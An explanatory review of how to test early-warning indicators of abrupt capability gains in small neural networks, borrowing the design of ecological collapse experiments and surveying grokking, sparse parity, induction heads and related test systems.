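# Inducing known capability transitions in small models to validate AI precursor indicators

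## What would a controlled collapse experiment look like for a neural network?

A precursor indicator is a quantity that researchers measure while training a neural network, hoping it will change before the network gains a new ability. Researchers are interested in such indicators because, as *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) describes, a network can gain a particular ability abruptly even though its average error declines smoothly over training. This abrupt change is called a transition. If the ability is dangerous, the developer would want to know in time to pause training or tighten security.

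The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a recent example of such an ability. With their safeguards switched off, the two models broke into the institute's hardest simulated computer network in every completed attempt. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in all of its attempts. This jump was between finished models, so it doesn't show how abruptly the ability changed during any one training run, but a developer would want warning of such a change.

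Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocol for severe risks, already relies on "early warning evaluations", which test how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability. It also uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. Google concedes that such assessments often involve some subjective analysis. They also depend largely on what a model can already do, so they would provide little warning of an ability that doesn't show in the model's behavior until it arrives.

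Another candidate is how accurately a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a shared measure to inform safety standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agreed that it can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training, but saw drawbacks in basing limits on it. Forecasting general strength is different from predicting when a specific ability will appear. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's curve.

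Researchers have proposed many more specialized indicators, but Howe objects that nobody had scored them as forecasts against both cases where the ability appeared and cases where it did not. Without such a test, a developer cannot tell whether a rising indicator means the ability is coming or whether the indicator rises in every training run, whether or not the ability follows. Ecologists had the same problem with warning signs of population collapse, and some of them addressed it by causing collapses on purpose.

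### Three deliberate collapses

The ecologists were testing a prediction from the theory of tipping points. As a system's current state becomes less stable near a tipping point, the system should recover more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. Its fluctuations should then grow larger and last longer.

John Drake and Blaine Griffen, in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010), tested for early warning signals in replicate laboratory populations of water fleas. They reduced the food for some populations and kept conditions constant for the rest. Four statistics signaled the coming transition as early as 110 days ahead, or about eight generations, and the populations in constant conditions did not show this pattern. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012),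 later objected that nobody had located the water fleas' tipping point directly by experiment and that the transition was not catastrophic.

Dai and colleagues studied population collapse in yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell, so they share the resulting sugars and grow poorly when the population is sparse. Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh medium. A higher dilution factor means a smaller fraction, and acts like a higher death rate. They started populations at many densities under eight dilution factors and recorded which survived. At a factor of 250, the populations always settled at a stable density. Between 500 and 1,600, they survived or died out depending on their starting density, and at higher factors they always collapsed.

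After locating the threshold, the team followed at least 46 replicates per condition for five days. Closer to the threshold, the relative size of the fluctuations grew more than fourfold, and the time over which they stayed correlated rose from under two days to more than a week. Theorists had also proposed skewness, the lopsidedness of the fluctuations, as a warning sign, but it showed no systematic change. A separate test supported the interpretation of the other statistics. After a day of salt shock, populations at low dilution recovered, while those at high dilution went extinct.

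Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) experimented on only two whole lakes in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*. They added 42 largemouth bass, in three batches, to a lake dominated by small plankton-eating fish, and left a nearby lake alone. More than a year before the food web finished changing, the chlorophyll level in the manipulated lake became more variable and slower to recover.

The untouched lake had the same weather, which helps rule out a hot summer as the cause. But bass already dominated it, so it was in roughly the state the manipulated lake was moving toward, and it cannot show what that lake would have done without the extra bass. Carpenter and colleagues also say they designed the experiment to give the signals the best possible chance. The record is weaker outside such conditions. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded, in the words of their title, that "early warning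 signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data." Success in a controlled experiment is therefore a minimum requirement for an indicator, but it does not guarantee success in the field.

### What each part of the design guards against

Between them the three experiments have five features that make their results worth more than a story about one collapse.

Replication helps distinguish a regular pattern from an accident. Before a single population dies out, it may fluctuate wildly for reasons specific to that population, and the lake experiment doesn't rule this out.

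Controlling the driver of a collapse helps the experimenter rule out coincidence. Fluctuations that grow in the month before a collapse might reflect the season or the age of the culture. If the fluctuations grow as the experimenter raises the dilution factor, those explanations become much less plausible.

Experimenters must know the threshold independently of the indicator. Otherwise they can't tell whether an alarm was early, late or wrong. This problem was the basis of the objection to the water-flea study, and it is why Dai and colleagues spent so much effort on their map.

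Undisturbed controls expose an indicator that would have risen anyway. Drake and Griffen's populations in constant conditions did this job.

Finally, the researchers must choose the indicator before they see the outcome. Suppose someone examines twenty worthless statistics after a collapse, and each had a 5 percent chance of rising beforehand by luck. If the statistics are independent, the chance that at least one rose is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Carpenter and colleagues partly avoided this problem by taking their expected signals from a model of the same lake that they had published three years earlier. However, neither they nor Dai and colleagues describe blind scoring in their main texts, so an experiment with neural networks should be stricter and score its indicators blind.

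### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training begins with random weights and proceeds in steps. At each step the training program feeds the network a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number for how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

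new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of text, and Pachocki's proposal is based on this loss. A run is one complete training, from the random start to the end of the budget.

Accuracy is easier to interpret than loss because it is the share of answers that are right. Training accuracy is measured on the examples used to train the network, and test accuracy on examples the researchers held back. A network with high training accuracy and poor test accuracy has memorized its examples without learning the rule behind them. During a training run, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can use later to measure things they did not record at the time.

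A single number, the seed, fixes the random starting weights and the random order of the examples. Runs that differ only in seed are replicates, much like yeast populations from one stock. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in seed, and the step at which they became able to continue a repeated sequence ranged from 5,650 to 7,400.

### Scoring an alarm

To score an indicator, researchers first need to define when the transition occurs. They can use the first training step at which the network passes a stated test of the ability. The pass mark should be absolute. Howe first set it at half of each run's maximum score, but an outlier late in one run distorted the threshold without any obvious sign of a problem. Howe replaced this with a fixed score that a network had to reach in two consecutive evaluations.

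An alarm is the moment the indicator crosses a threshold the researchers fixed beforehand. Lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the event.

In a hypothetical run of 8,000 steps, a network learns to add. The researchers test it every 100 steps and count addition as learned once accuracy reaches at least 90 percent on two tests in a row. Accuracy stays near zero until step 4,700, then climbs to 92 percent at step 5,000 and 95 percent at step 5,100. The event is therefore at step 5,000, the first of the two passing tests. A measurement of the network's internals crosses its alarm threshold at step 4,000, which gives a lead time of 1,000 steps. If it had crossed at step 5,200, the researchers would have had no warning.

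In a second run, called a blocked run, the researchers remove the examples that teach addition, so the network cannot learn to add. If the indicator crosses its threshold in this run too, the alarm is false. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without a transition in which the indicator raises an alarm, so 2 alarms in 20 such runs is a rate of 10 percent.

Lead time means little without this second number. A rule that raises the alarm at step 1 of every run has a long lead time but is useless. Any rule that looks only at the step counter is also useless, though less obviously. In Howe's 30 runs, an alarm raised at step 5,000 would have preceded every event by between 650 and 2,400 steps, without measuring anything about the networks. Two parts of the ecological design expose this kind of rule. Blocked runs expose it because it raises the alarm in them as well. A driver exposes it because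 researchers can move the transition to step 2,000 or step 20,000, which makes an alarm at step 5,000 too late or far too early.

With these terms the ecological design translates as follows.

| Element | Ecological experiments | Training experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Replicates | At least 46 yeast populations per condition | Many runs that differ only in seed |
| Driver | Food supply, daily dilution, added bass | A training setting that brings the transition forward or delays it |
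| Known threshold | The dilution factor above which every yeast population collapses | The event, dated by a stated test |
| Undisturbed controls | Water fleas in constant conditions, the untouched lake | Blocked runs |
| Indicator chosen in advance | Statistics from theory and an earlier lake model | An alarm rule whose every constant is on record before the test runs exist |

### Where the comparison fits badly

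Ecologists watch for the loss of something they can already measure, such as the density of a yeast population, which fluctuates long before the population collapses. AI developers mostly fear that a network will gain an ability. Before the gain, the network's behavior may offer nothing to track because its score on the relevant test is at chance, so the indicator has to come from elsewhere, such as the network's internals. Networks can also lose abilities. Howe found that one small public language model partly lost its copying mechanism late in training. But gains are usually the dangerous case, and researchers must name the ability in advance to write the test that dates its arrival. An experiment of this kind can therefore validate an indicator for a named ability, but it provides little evidence about abilities that nobody thought to test for.

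The threshold is also less clearly defined in a training run than in the yeast experiment. The growing conditions determine the threshold beyond which yeast populations collapse, however the researchers define collapse. In a training run, the timing of the event depends on the accuracy researchers choose as the pass mark. If accuracy rises from 5 to 95 percent within a few hundred steps, the choice hardly matters. If accuracy climbs slowly, the choice could move the event, and with it the lead time, by thousands of steps, which is one reason to begin with abilities that appear abruptly.

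A deeper mismatch is in what pushes the system toward its transition. Dai and colleagues held the dilution factor fixed and let each population settle before they measured it. Carpenter and colleagues pushed their lake slowly compared with the response of the plankton, and they warn that the signals may fail when a system is forced across its threshold too fast. A network in training does not settle in this way, because the training program changes it at every step, and those same changes carry it toward the transition. The driver in the table does not provide a slow push either. In the simplest design, the researchers set it once before each run and compare runs with different settings, rather than raising it gradually until the network tips. If the statistics of slowing down failed in a network, the ecological theory could still be right about lakes, and if they worked, their success would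 still need an explanation.

Dai and colleagues calculated fluctuations across dozens of populations at once, but a developer training one very large model has only a single run. The developer's situation is closer to that of Carpenter and colleagues, who computed their statistics from the preceding 28 days of data on one lake. Replicates can show whether an indicator works, but a developer has to be able to compute it from one run.

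In other respects, a network is easier to study than a lake. Researchers can read every weight, while ecologists have to rely on measurements such as chlorophyll and fish counts. Researchers can also return a network to an earlier state, which nobody can do with a lake. Carpenter and colleagues note that their experiment could not show whether prompt action after a warning would have reversed the shift. In the invented run above, the researchers could reload the checkpoint from step 4,000, when the alarm sounded, and train from it several times, with and without the addition examples, to see whether the event still occurs.

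## Which abrupt transitions in small models can serve as test systems?

Yeast suited Dai and colleagues because a population collapses within days, one experiment can hold dozens of populations, and the shared digestion of sugar explains why sparse populations die. An experiment on training needs a similarly convenient system, with a small network and a task on which an ability appears abruptly in run after run.

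Four properties make a transition useful as a test system. The jump in performance should be abrupt, so that the measured time of the transition hardly depends on the threshold chosen. Each run should take little compute, because estimating a false-alarm rate requires many runs. An indicator that gives a false alarm in 5 percent of runs where the transition is blocked would still have about an 8 percent chance of giving none in 50 such runs. Researchers should understand the mechanism behind the ability, so that they can check whether it has formed inside a network without relying on the indicator under test. They should also be able to change when the transition happens, since otherwise a rule based only on the number of training steps could pass the test.

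### Modular addition

The most studied candidate is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number p. With p = 97, the sum 60 + 50 = 110 becomes 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others.

This line of work began with *Grokking*, in which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, reads a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words but here are numbers and symbols. To the network, 60 and 61 start out as unrelated symbols, and it can learn their order only from the equations it sees.

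Power and colleagues found that the networks first memorized the training equations and much later suddenly began to solve the others. They called this grokking. Their most dramatic example used division instead of addition, again with p = 97 and half of the table for training. The network had nearly memorized its equations within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy hardly moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to approach 100 percent. Networks can generalize much sooner on addition. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a network on half of the addition pairs for p = 97. It memorized them in under 300 steps and generalized at about step 7,000.

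Notsawo and colleagues date four moments in a run: when training accuracy first rises above zero, when it reaches 100 percent, and the same two moments for test accuracy. The last is a natural choice for the event. They also point out that nobody can train a network forever, so a run that has not grokked might still do so with more training.

The reason for the delay became clearer when Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned. They trained one-layer transformers on 30 percent of the pairs for p = 113. The finished network adds by rotation:

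1. It places each number on a circle. The number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of a and b into those of a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A sum of 113 or more simply goes past a full turn, which takes care of the remainder.
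3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This equals 1, the highest possible value, when c is correct.
4. It adds up these cosines over several frequencies and favors the answer with the highest total.

The last step matters because, with a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies, whose waves peak together only at the right answer. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95 percent of frequencies.

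Knowing the circuit made it possible to track its growth with two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before the visible jump. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are left in the network's output. It falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies and survive this removal, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

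These measures divide the run into three phases. (Each step used all the training examples, so the paper's epochs are also steps.) Up to step 1,400, the network memorizes, and excluded loss falls along with training loss. From step 1,400 to 9,400, the circuit forms. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while ordinary training and test loss stay flat. Test loss drops suddenly only at the end of this gradual process, between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when the network sheds its memorized answers.

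Weight decay, a pull toward smaller weights at every training step, appears to drive both of the later phases. The rotation circuit needs smaller weights than the memorized answers, so weight decay favors it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, describes this as a competition between two circuits. This explanation led to the prediction that a network could "ungrok", or lose its ability to generalize, and experiments confirmed it.

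Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay in grokking by the overall size of the weights. Training loss plotted against that size is shaped like an L, and test loss like a U, so a network with large weights can fit every training example while still outside the range where it generalizes. Using this explanation, they induced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

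The progress measures have a drawback as indicators because the researchers identified the key frequencies from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this is typical of progress measures, and Nanda and colleagues concede that theirs do not predict when the jump will come. In a validation experiment, the measures are more useful as a record of when the circuit formed, which researchers can use to judge other indicators.

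Even an answer key of this sort needs controls. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) showed in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* that a related filter, which keeps every frequency of a + b, is equivalent to averaging the network's output over all pairs with the same sum. If even one of those pairs was in the training set, its memorized answer can determine the average. A lookup table that has learned no arithmetic can therefore score 100 percent after filtering.

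Modular arithmetic takes little compute and is easy to adjust. Power and colleagues note that a single graphics processor is enough to reproduce their experiments quickly. On a related task, they found that removing one percent of the training data could lengthen the time before the transition by 40 to 50 percent. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) used a much smaller network, with 11,856 parameters, or adjustable values. A representative run took 67 seconds on an ordinary processor. On addition with p = 10, ten runs with different random seeds made the transition between epochs 320 and 760.

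In such a small network, memorization preceded generalization only narrowly. The network also didn't arrange its numbers on the textbook circle, so researchers can't assume that every network that groks uses the mechanism Nanda and colleagues found. Ootani also changed the number of processor threads, which alters only the order in which the computer adds up rounded numbers. This changed whether the network grokked in 49 of 300 same-seed comparisons, although the overall success rate did not detectably change. Matched runs therefore need the same numerical environment as well as the same seed.

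### Sparse parity

Networks trained on sparse parity show a long wait similar to the one in grokking, even though they see fresh examples at every step and so have nothing to memorize. The wait in grokking may therefore be more than a side effect of memorization.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman et al., 2022) introduced sparse parity as a test case for abrupt learning. Each example is a string of n random bits. The experimenter secretly picks k positions, and the correct answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A guess with two correct positions and one wrong one predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, because the missing bit reverses the answer half of the time. Accuracy can therefore stay near 50 percent until the network has nearly found the solution.

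Many kinds of network solved the task anyway, usually after a long plateau and then a rapid fall in error. Barak and colleagues give good evidence that the networks weren't finding the answer by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed early by chance, yet none of a million trials succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended heavily on the starting weights and much less on the random order of the examples.

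The networks instead amplified a faint signal. Averaged over all examples, the slope of the loss is slightly steeper for weights attached to the secret bits than for the rest. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. Each training step strengthens the relevant weights a little more than the others, long before the difference affects accuracy. They proved that for a simplified network with k of at least 3, as n grows, the error rate is at least 49 percent for almost all of the time before success.

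This progress is visible in a simple measure, the largest change in any one weight since the start of training. This measure grew gradually during the plateau and distinguished these runs from training on noise. Training on noise is a natural blocked run because there is no rule to find.

Sparse parity takes little compute, and researchers can delay the transition by raising n or k. Its main weakness is reliability. Barak and colleagues counted a configuration as successful if at least 20 percent of 25 trials solved the task at some learning rate within 100,000 steps, so experimenters should expect some runs not to solve it in the time allowed. The choice of network also matters, because two of the designs they tried showed no plateau. The theory is incomplete, since the proof for a standard two-layer network assumes special starting weights and very large batches, while the experiments worked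 without either.

### Induction heads

Arithmetic and parity are far removed from what language models do. Induction heads are closer, because they form during ordinary training on text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) tracked their formation in 34 transformers.

An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Every position has a key, which describes what is there, and the current position has a query, which describes what would be useful. The head copies from the positions whose keys match the query. An induction head uses this machinery to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later contains "Ada" again, and each name is a single token:

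1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" copies into every position the identity of the token before it. The position of "Lovelace" now also carries the information that "Ada" came just before.
2. In the second layer, the query at the new "Ada" matches positions that come just after an "Ada". The position of "Lovelace" fits.
3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" from there and raises its probability as the next token.

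This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training.

A model with one layer cannot do it, because the heads in a layer all work in parallel from the same input. When they compute their keys, the position of "Lovelace" contains only "Lovelace", so a query for something that follows "Ada" has nothing to match. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture to mix the preceding token into each key, and one-layer models then gained the ability. However, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) mention in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that one layer can be enough if the network is exponentially wider.

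To measure the effect on behavior, Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 500th and the 50th token of a text. In models with at least two layers, the later token's advantage grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of loss, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the advantage. For large models the evidence is only correlational, partly because the researchers had as few as 15 checkpoints of a run.

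This transition is less sharp than it first appears. The window covers only 1 to 2 percent of a large model's training, but by the end of it the model has had twice as much training as at the start. The transition's timing also depends on what researchers measure. Aoyama and colleagues found that the heads' attention to the right position always jumped before the model's success at completing repeated sequences did. An experimenter who treated the jump in attention as the indicator and the jump in success as the event would get some lead time, but might only be measuring one process at two points.

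Training a model to form induction heads takes more compute than training one on the arithmetic tasks, though far less than training a commercial model. Aoyama and colleagues used two-layer models with 50 million parameters and trained each on a billion tokens. Howe's 30 runs on this kind of copying show that dozens of replicates are feasible. The heads also form at an unusually regular time, which Aoyama and colleagues could predict closely from the batch size and the length of the texts. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that, on a minimal version of the task, movement along only three directions in weight space accounts for the formation of the head, and that the time this takes grows with the square of the text length.

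### Deep linear networks

Aoyama and colleagues had to train models before they could fit their timing rule. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, a much simpler system in which researchers can calculate the time of each jump from the training equations. Each layer of these networks only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A stack of such layers can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently, with long plateaus followed by rapid improvement.

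Take one association between an input pattern and an output pattern, with strength s in the training data. The network's version of it has strength a, which is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight. If both start out tiny, both barely move, and they speed each other up as they grow. When the two layers start out equal, a follows

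τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate and t counts steps. Growth is slow while a is small, fastest halfway to s, and slow again as a approaches s. Solving the equation gives the time it takes to get from a starting strength a₀ to a chosen strength a_f:

t = (τ/2s) · ln[a_f(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a_f))]

Suppose the learning rate is 0.001, so τ = 1,000, and s = 2. We define the event as the network having learned half of the association, so a_f = 1. If the starting strength a₀ is 0.001, the event comes after 250 × ln(1,999), or about 1,900 steps. If a₀ is 0.0001, it comes after 250 × ln(19,999), or about 2,480 steps. Each tenfold change in a₀ therefore moves the event by about 576 steps, and an experimenter can calculate its timing before the run begins.

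By this formula, the climb from 10 to 90 percent of the final strength takes 250 × ln 81, or about 1,100 steps, in both cases. A smaller starting strength lengthens the plateau but doesn't speed up the climb. In the first case, the plateau before the 10 percent mark lasts about 1,350 steps, hardly longer than the climb. To make the transition look sudden by comparison with the plateau, the experimenter has to start much closer to zero. Saxe and colleagues used a starting strength of one millionth for their own comparison, which would give a plateau of about 3,080 steps at the settings in this example.

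If the data contain several associations, the network learns the strongest first, and the loss can fall in steps. The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs, a small learning rate and starting weights that keep the associations from interfering. Saxe and colleagues found it a reasonable approximation for networks that started from small random weights, and even for a network with nonlinear units, though they cautioned that how well it matches nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

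Deep linear networks are a good first test. If an indicator gives no warning in a system where the right answer can be calculated, there is little reason to try it elsewhere. Success would be much weaker evidence, because so few quantities change during the run that almost anything a researcher measures will follow the growth of *a*.

### Losing an ability

In all of these systems a network gains an ability, whereas the yeast and the water fleas died out. The closest match to that kind of collapse comes from Janati and colleagues, whose networks learned modular addition and then lost the ability.

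Janati and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 30 percent of the pairs for p = 113, using Muon for the internal weights. Muon is an optimizer, a rule for turning the slopes of the loss into changes in the weights. It rescales each change, so the weights keep moving at nearly the same pace even when the slopes have almost vanished. The five runs they chose for close study had all learned the task by step 6,000. The first failures they captured in these runs came at steps 17,494, 17,721, 18,069, 16,308 and 16,056.

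In each run, a single training step caused most of the drop in test accuracy. In the worst run, accuracy fell from 99.99 to 0.93 percent, about the level of chance. The other four runs ended up between 9 and 66 percent.

The fault was in the readout, the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a choice of answer. The features could still support correct addition. When Janati and colleagues combined the features from after the bad step with the readout from before it, accuracy was between 91 and 100 percent. By the time of the failure, the features had acquired a very large component that was the same for every input. The change in the readout, multiplied by this component, shifted each possible answer's score by an amount that did not depend on the question.

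Rounding errors contributed to the collapse. When the loss is almost zero, the standard method of computing its gradients loses precision. Janati and colleagues restarted all five runs from their exact states at step 6,000 with a more precise calculation, and none had collapsed by step 100,000. The restarted runs are close to an ideal undisturbed control because they share the original runs' weights and history up to step 6,000.

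The control works only for this design, though. In a variant that rescales the signals between layers, all four new runs collapsed even with the precise calculation, and the damage came from a different set of weights. Some runs that used the more common AdamW optimizer throughout also collapsed, so Muon is not the only cause. Because the researchers selected the five runs, the results don't show how common such failures are.

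The collapse also differs from extinction in that it can reverse. In a separate run, test accuracy fell from 100 percent at step 44,700 to 19 percent ten steps later, then recovered to 99.9 percent within 300 steps. Just before the failure, the training loss was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so anyone watching only the loss would have thought the network was nearly perfect.

### Choosing a system

Modular addition is the best general-purpose choice because it shows a dramatic jump, its runs take little compute, and researchers have reverse-engineered its circuit. However, the jump comes after the circuit has formed, so an indicator may detect the completed circuit instead of forecasting it. Sparse parity is a useful second system because its delay doesn't depend on memorization. An indicator that works on both is less likely to be responding to something specific to grokking. An indicator meant for language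 models should also be tested on induction heads, even though each run takes more compute.

| System | How abrupt is it? | Cost of a run | Understanding of the mechanism | What sets the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Test accuracy jumps, often long after memorization | About a minute for the smallest models | Complete for a one-layer network, but smaller ones may differ | Amount of training data, weight decay |
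| Sparse parity | Long plateau near 50 percent accuracy, then a rapid rise | Low, with up to 100,000 steps of a small network | Good, with proofs for simplified cases | Number of bits, number of secret bits |
| Induction heads | Moderate, since the amount of training doubles during the window | Up to a billion tokens for a 50-million-parameter model | Good in small models, indirect in large ones | Batch size, text length |
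| Deep linear networks | Depends on how close to zero the weights start | Very low | Exact under stated assumptions | Starting strength, learning rate, strength of the association |
| Collapse after grokking | Most of the damage in one step | 16,000 to 18,000 steps of a one-layer transformer | Good for the damaging step, partial for the build-up | No precise control yet, though more precise arithmetic prevents it in one design |

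## Can experimenters set when a transition comes, or prevent it?

Dai and colleagues could make yeast populations collapse by raising the dilution factor and keep others alive by leaving it low. To test a precursor indicator on neural networks, an experimenter likewise needs to be able to move the transition and to prevent it. Several methods bring transitions forward or delay them, some by a factor of ten or more. It has been harder to show that a transition will never come, because a very slow run looks the same as one that can't make the transition.

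### Three ways to know the timing

In the best case, experimenters can calculate the time of a transition from the training equations, as Saxe and colleagues did for deep linear networks. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, extended this approach to sparse parity. Their dataset mixes five parity tasks, each with its own three secret bits, and some tasks are much more common than others. The network's strength on each task follows an S-shaped curve, which reaches half its final height at step

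t = ln(S/R₀ − 1) / (2η · p · B² · S)

Here S is the final strength, R₀ the starting strength, η the learning rate and p the share of examples that belong to the task. B² corrects for the extra time an ordinary network needs to find the secret bits, which are built into the simplified model. Nam and colleagues set B² to 1/22 by training a network on a single task. With that one constant, the formula predicted when a network trained on all five tasks would learn each one.

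The time to learn a task is inversely proportional to its frequency p, so a task that is a third as common takes three times as long. In one of their mixtures, the frequency of a task falls as 1/k^1.6, where k is its rank. The second task should therefore take about 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long. A single run contains five transitions at predictable intervals, which is convenient for testing indicators.

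*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) solves a linear model of grokking in which the delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ). Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and β is the momentum, the share of each step's movement that carries over into the next. Delays in modular addition followed the same scaling.

Where no such theory exists, experimenters can fit a law to earlier runs. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic with 384 combinations of settings. Of the 356 runs that completed, 297 generalized within 150,000 steps, at a time T that roughly followed

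T ∝ D^−2.04 · λ^−0.64 · η^−0.50 · H^−0.27

D is the share of all number pairs used for training, and H is the width of the network. Doubling the data cuts the time to about a quarter, while doubling the width cuts it by only about 17 percent. When Kataria held back all runs at one value of a setting and predicted them from the runs at other values, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and one in ten was off by a factor of 2.5 or more.

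Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, made more accurate predictions by adding a measurement taken during the run. They calibrated a formula on one combination of settings, then used it to predict the delay between memorization and generalization in 26 other runs. The average error was 17.7 percent, although the delays varied 41-fold. Replicates with identical settings differ by about 20 percent, so there was little room for improvement. An earlier version from the same group, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), had an error of 34.6 percent.

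Both formulas require the size of the network's weights at the moment of memorization, so they cannot predict the transition's date before the run starts. Using them also weakens the test of an indicator, because the "known" date then comes from the same sort of internal measurement as the indicator. Kataria's law avoids this problem by using only settings that the experimenter chooses in advance. The delay is inversely proportional to weight decay and to the learning rate in Kim's law and in that of Truong and colleagues, whereas the exponents in Kataria's law are well below 1. Because the laws differ in this way, experimenters should calibrate a law on the exact system they are using.

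Without a theory or a law, experimenters know only how the timing varies across replicates. For small models from the public Pythia family, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) predicts that attention to the preceding token will begin between steps 512 and 2,000. The attention heads responsible form in different places in different runs. This range is enough to score lead times because researchers can date the event in each run afterward. But they can't use it to move the event, so a rule based only on the step count may still pass validation.

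### Data coverage and weight decay

The simplest control is coverage, the share of possible questions used for training. Ootani studied this with the 11,856-parameter model, using sums of two products such as (a·b + c·d) mod 10. The four digits give 10,000 possible questions.

| Task | Coverage at which runs begin to generalize |
|---|---|
| (a·b + c·d) mod 7 | About 10 percent |
| (a·b + c·d) mod 9 | About 10 to 20 percent |
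| (a·b + c·d) mod 10 | About 20 to 40 percent |

The threshold rises with the modulus, which is the number of different answers. These first figures come from three to five seeds each, but a larger comparison supports them. At 20 percent coverage, all ten runs succeeded with modulus 8 and four of ten with modulus 10. At 30 percent, all ten runs succeeded with each modulus. Replacing the formula with (a + b)·(c + d) made little difference.

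The pattern is not reliable enough to replace a measurement. On a smaller task at 30 percent coverage, none of ten runs succeeded with modulus 5, while all ten did with modulus 6. Ootani attributes the difference to whether the modulus divides evenly into the ten digits.

Weight decay, by contrast, has an optimum. On simple addition modulo 10 with 80 percent coverage, 20 percent of runs grokked without weight decay, 27 percent at a decay of 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1 and 0 percent at 1.0. The best value depends on the network. In Kataria's experiments, nearly every run generalized at a decay of 1.0 or more, but fewer than 60 percent did at 0.1.

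Raising the weight decay or cutting the data can push the success rate to zero, but the resulting networks aren't equally useful for counting false alarms. At a decay of 1.0, the accuracy of Ootani's networks on unseen questions averaged 2 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing. The penalty had apparently prevented useful learning. An indicator that stays quiet in such a network might still raise a false alarm in a healthy one. A network with too little data is a better comparison, because it can still memorize its examples and do much of what a normal run does before the transition.

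However, low coverage may only delay the transition. By Kataria's exponent, cutting coverage from 40 to 10 percent would make the transition come about 17 times later. Ootani stopped training after at most 1,500 epochs, or passes through the training examples. With a quarter of the examples, an epoch has a quarter of the steps, so the low-coverage networks were trained for fewer steps even though they probably needed more.

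### Weight norm

A more precise control is the weight norm, the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). It rises while a network memorizes, then falls under weight decay. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained normally on a given task grok at nearly the same norm. For addition with p = 59, the norm at grokking varied by only 1 to 2 percent as the share of pairs used for training ranged from 30 to 65 percent.

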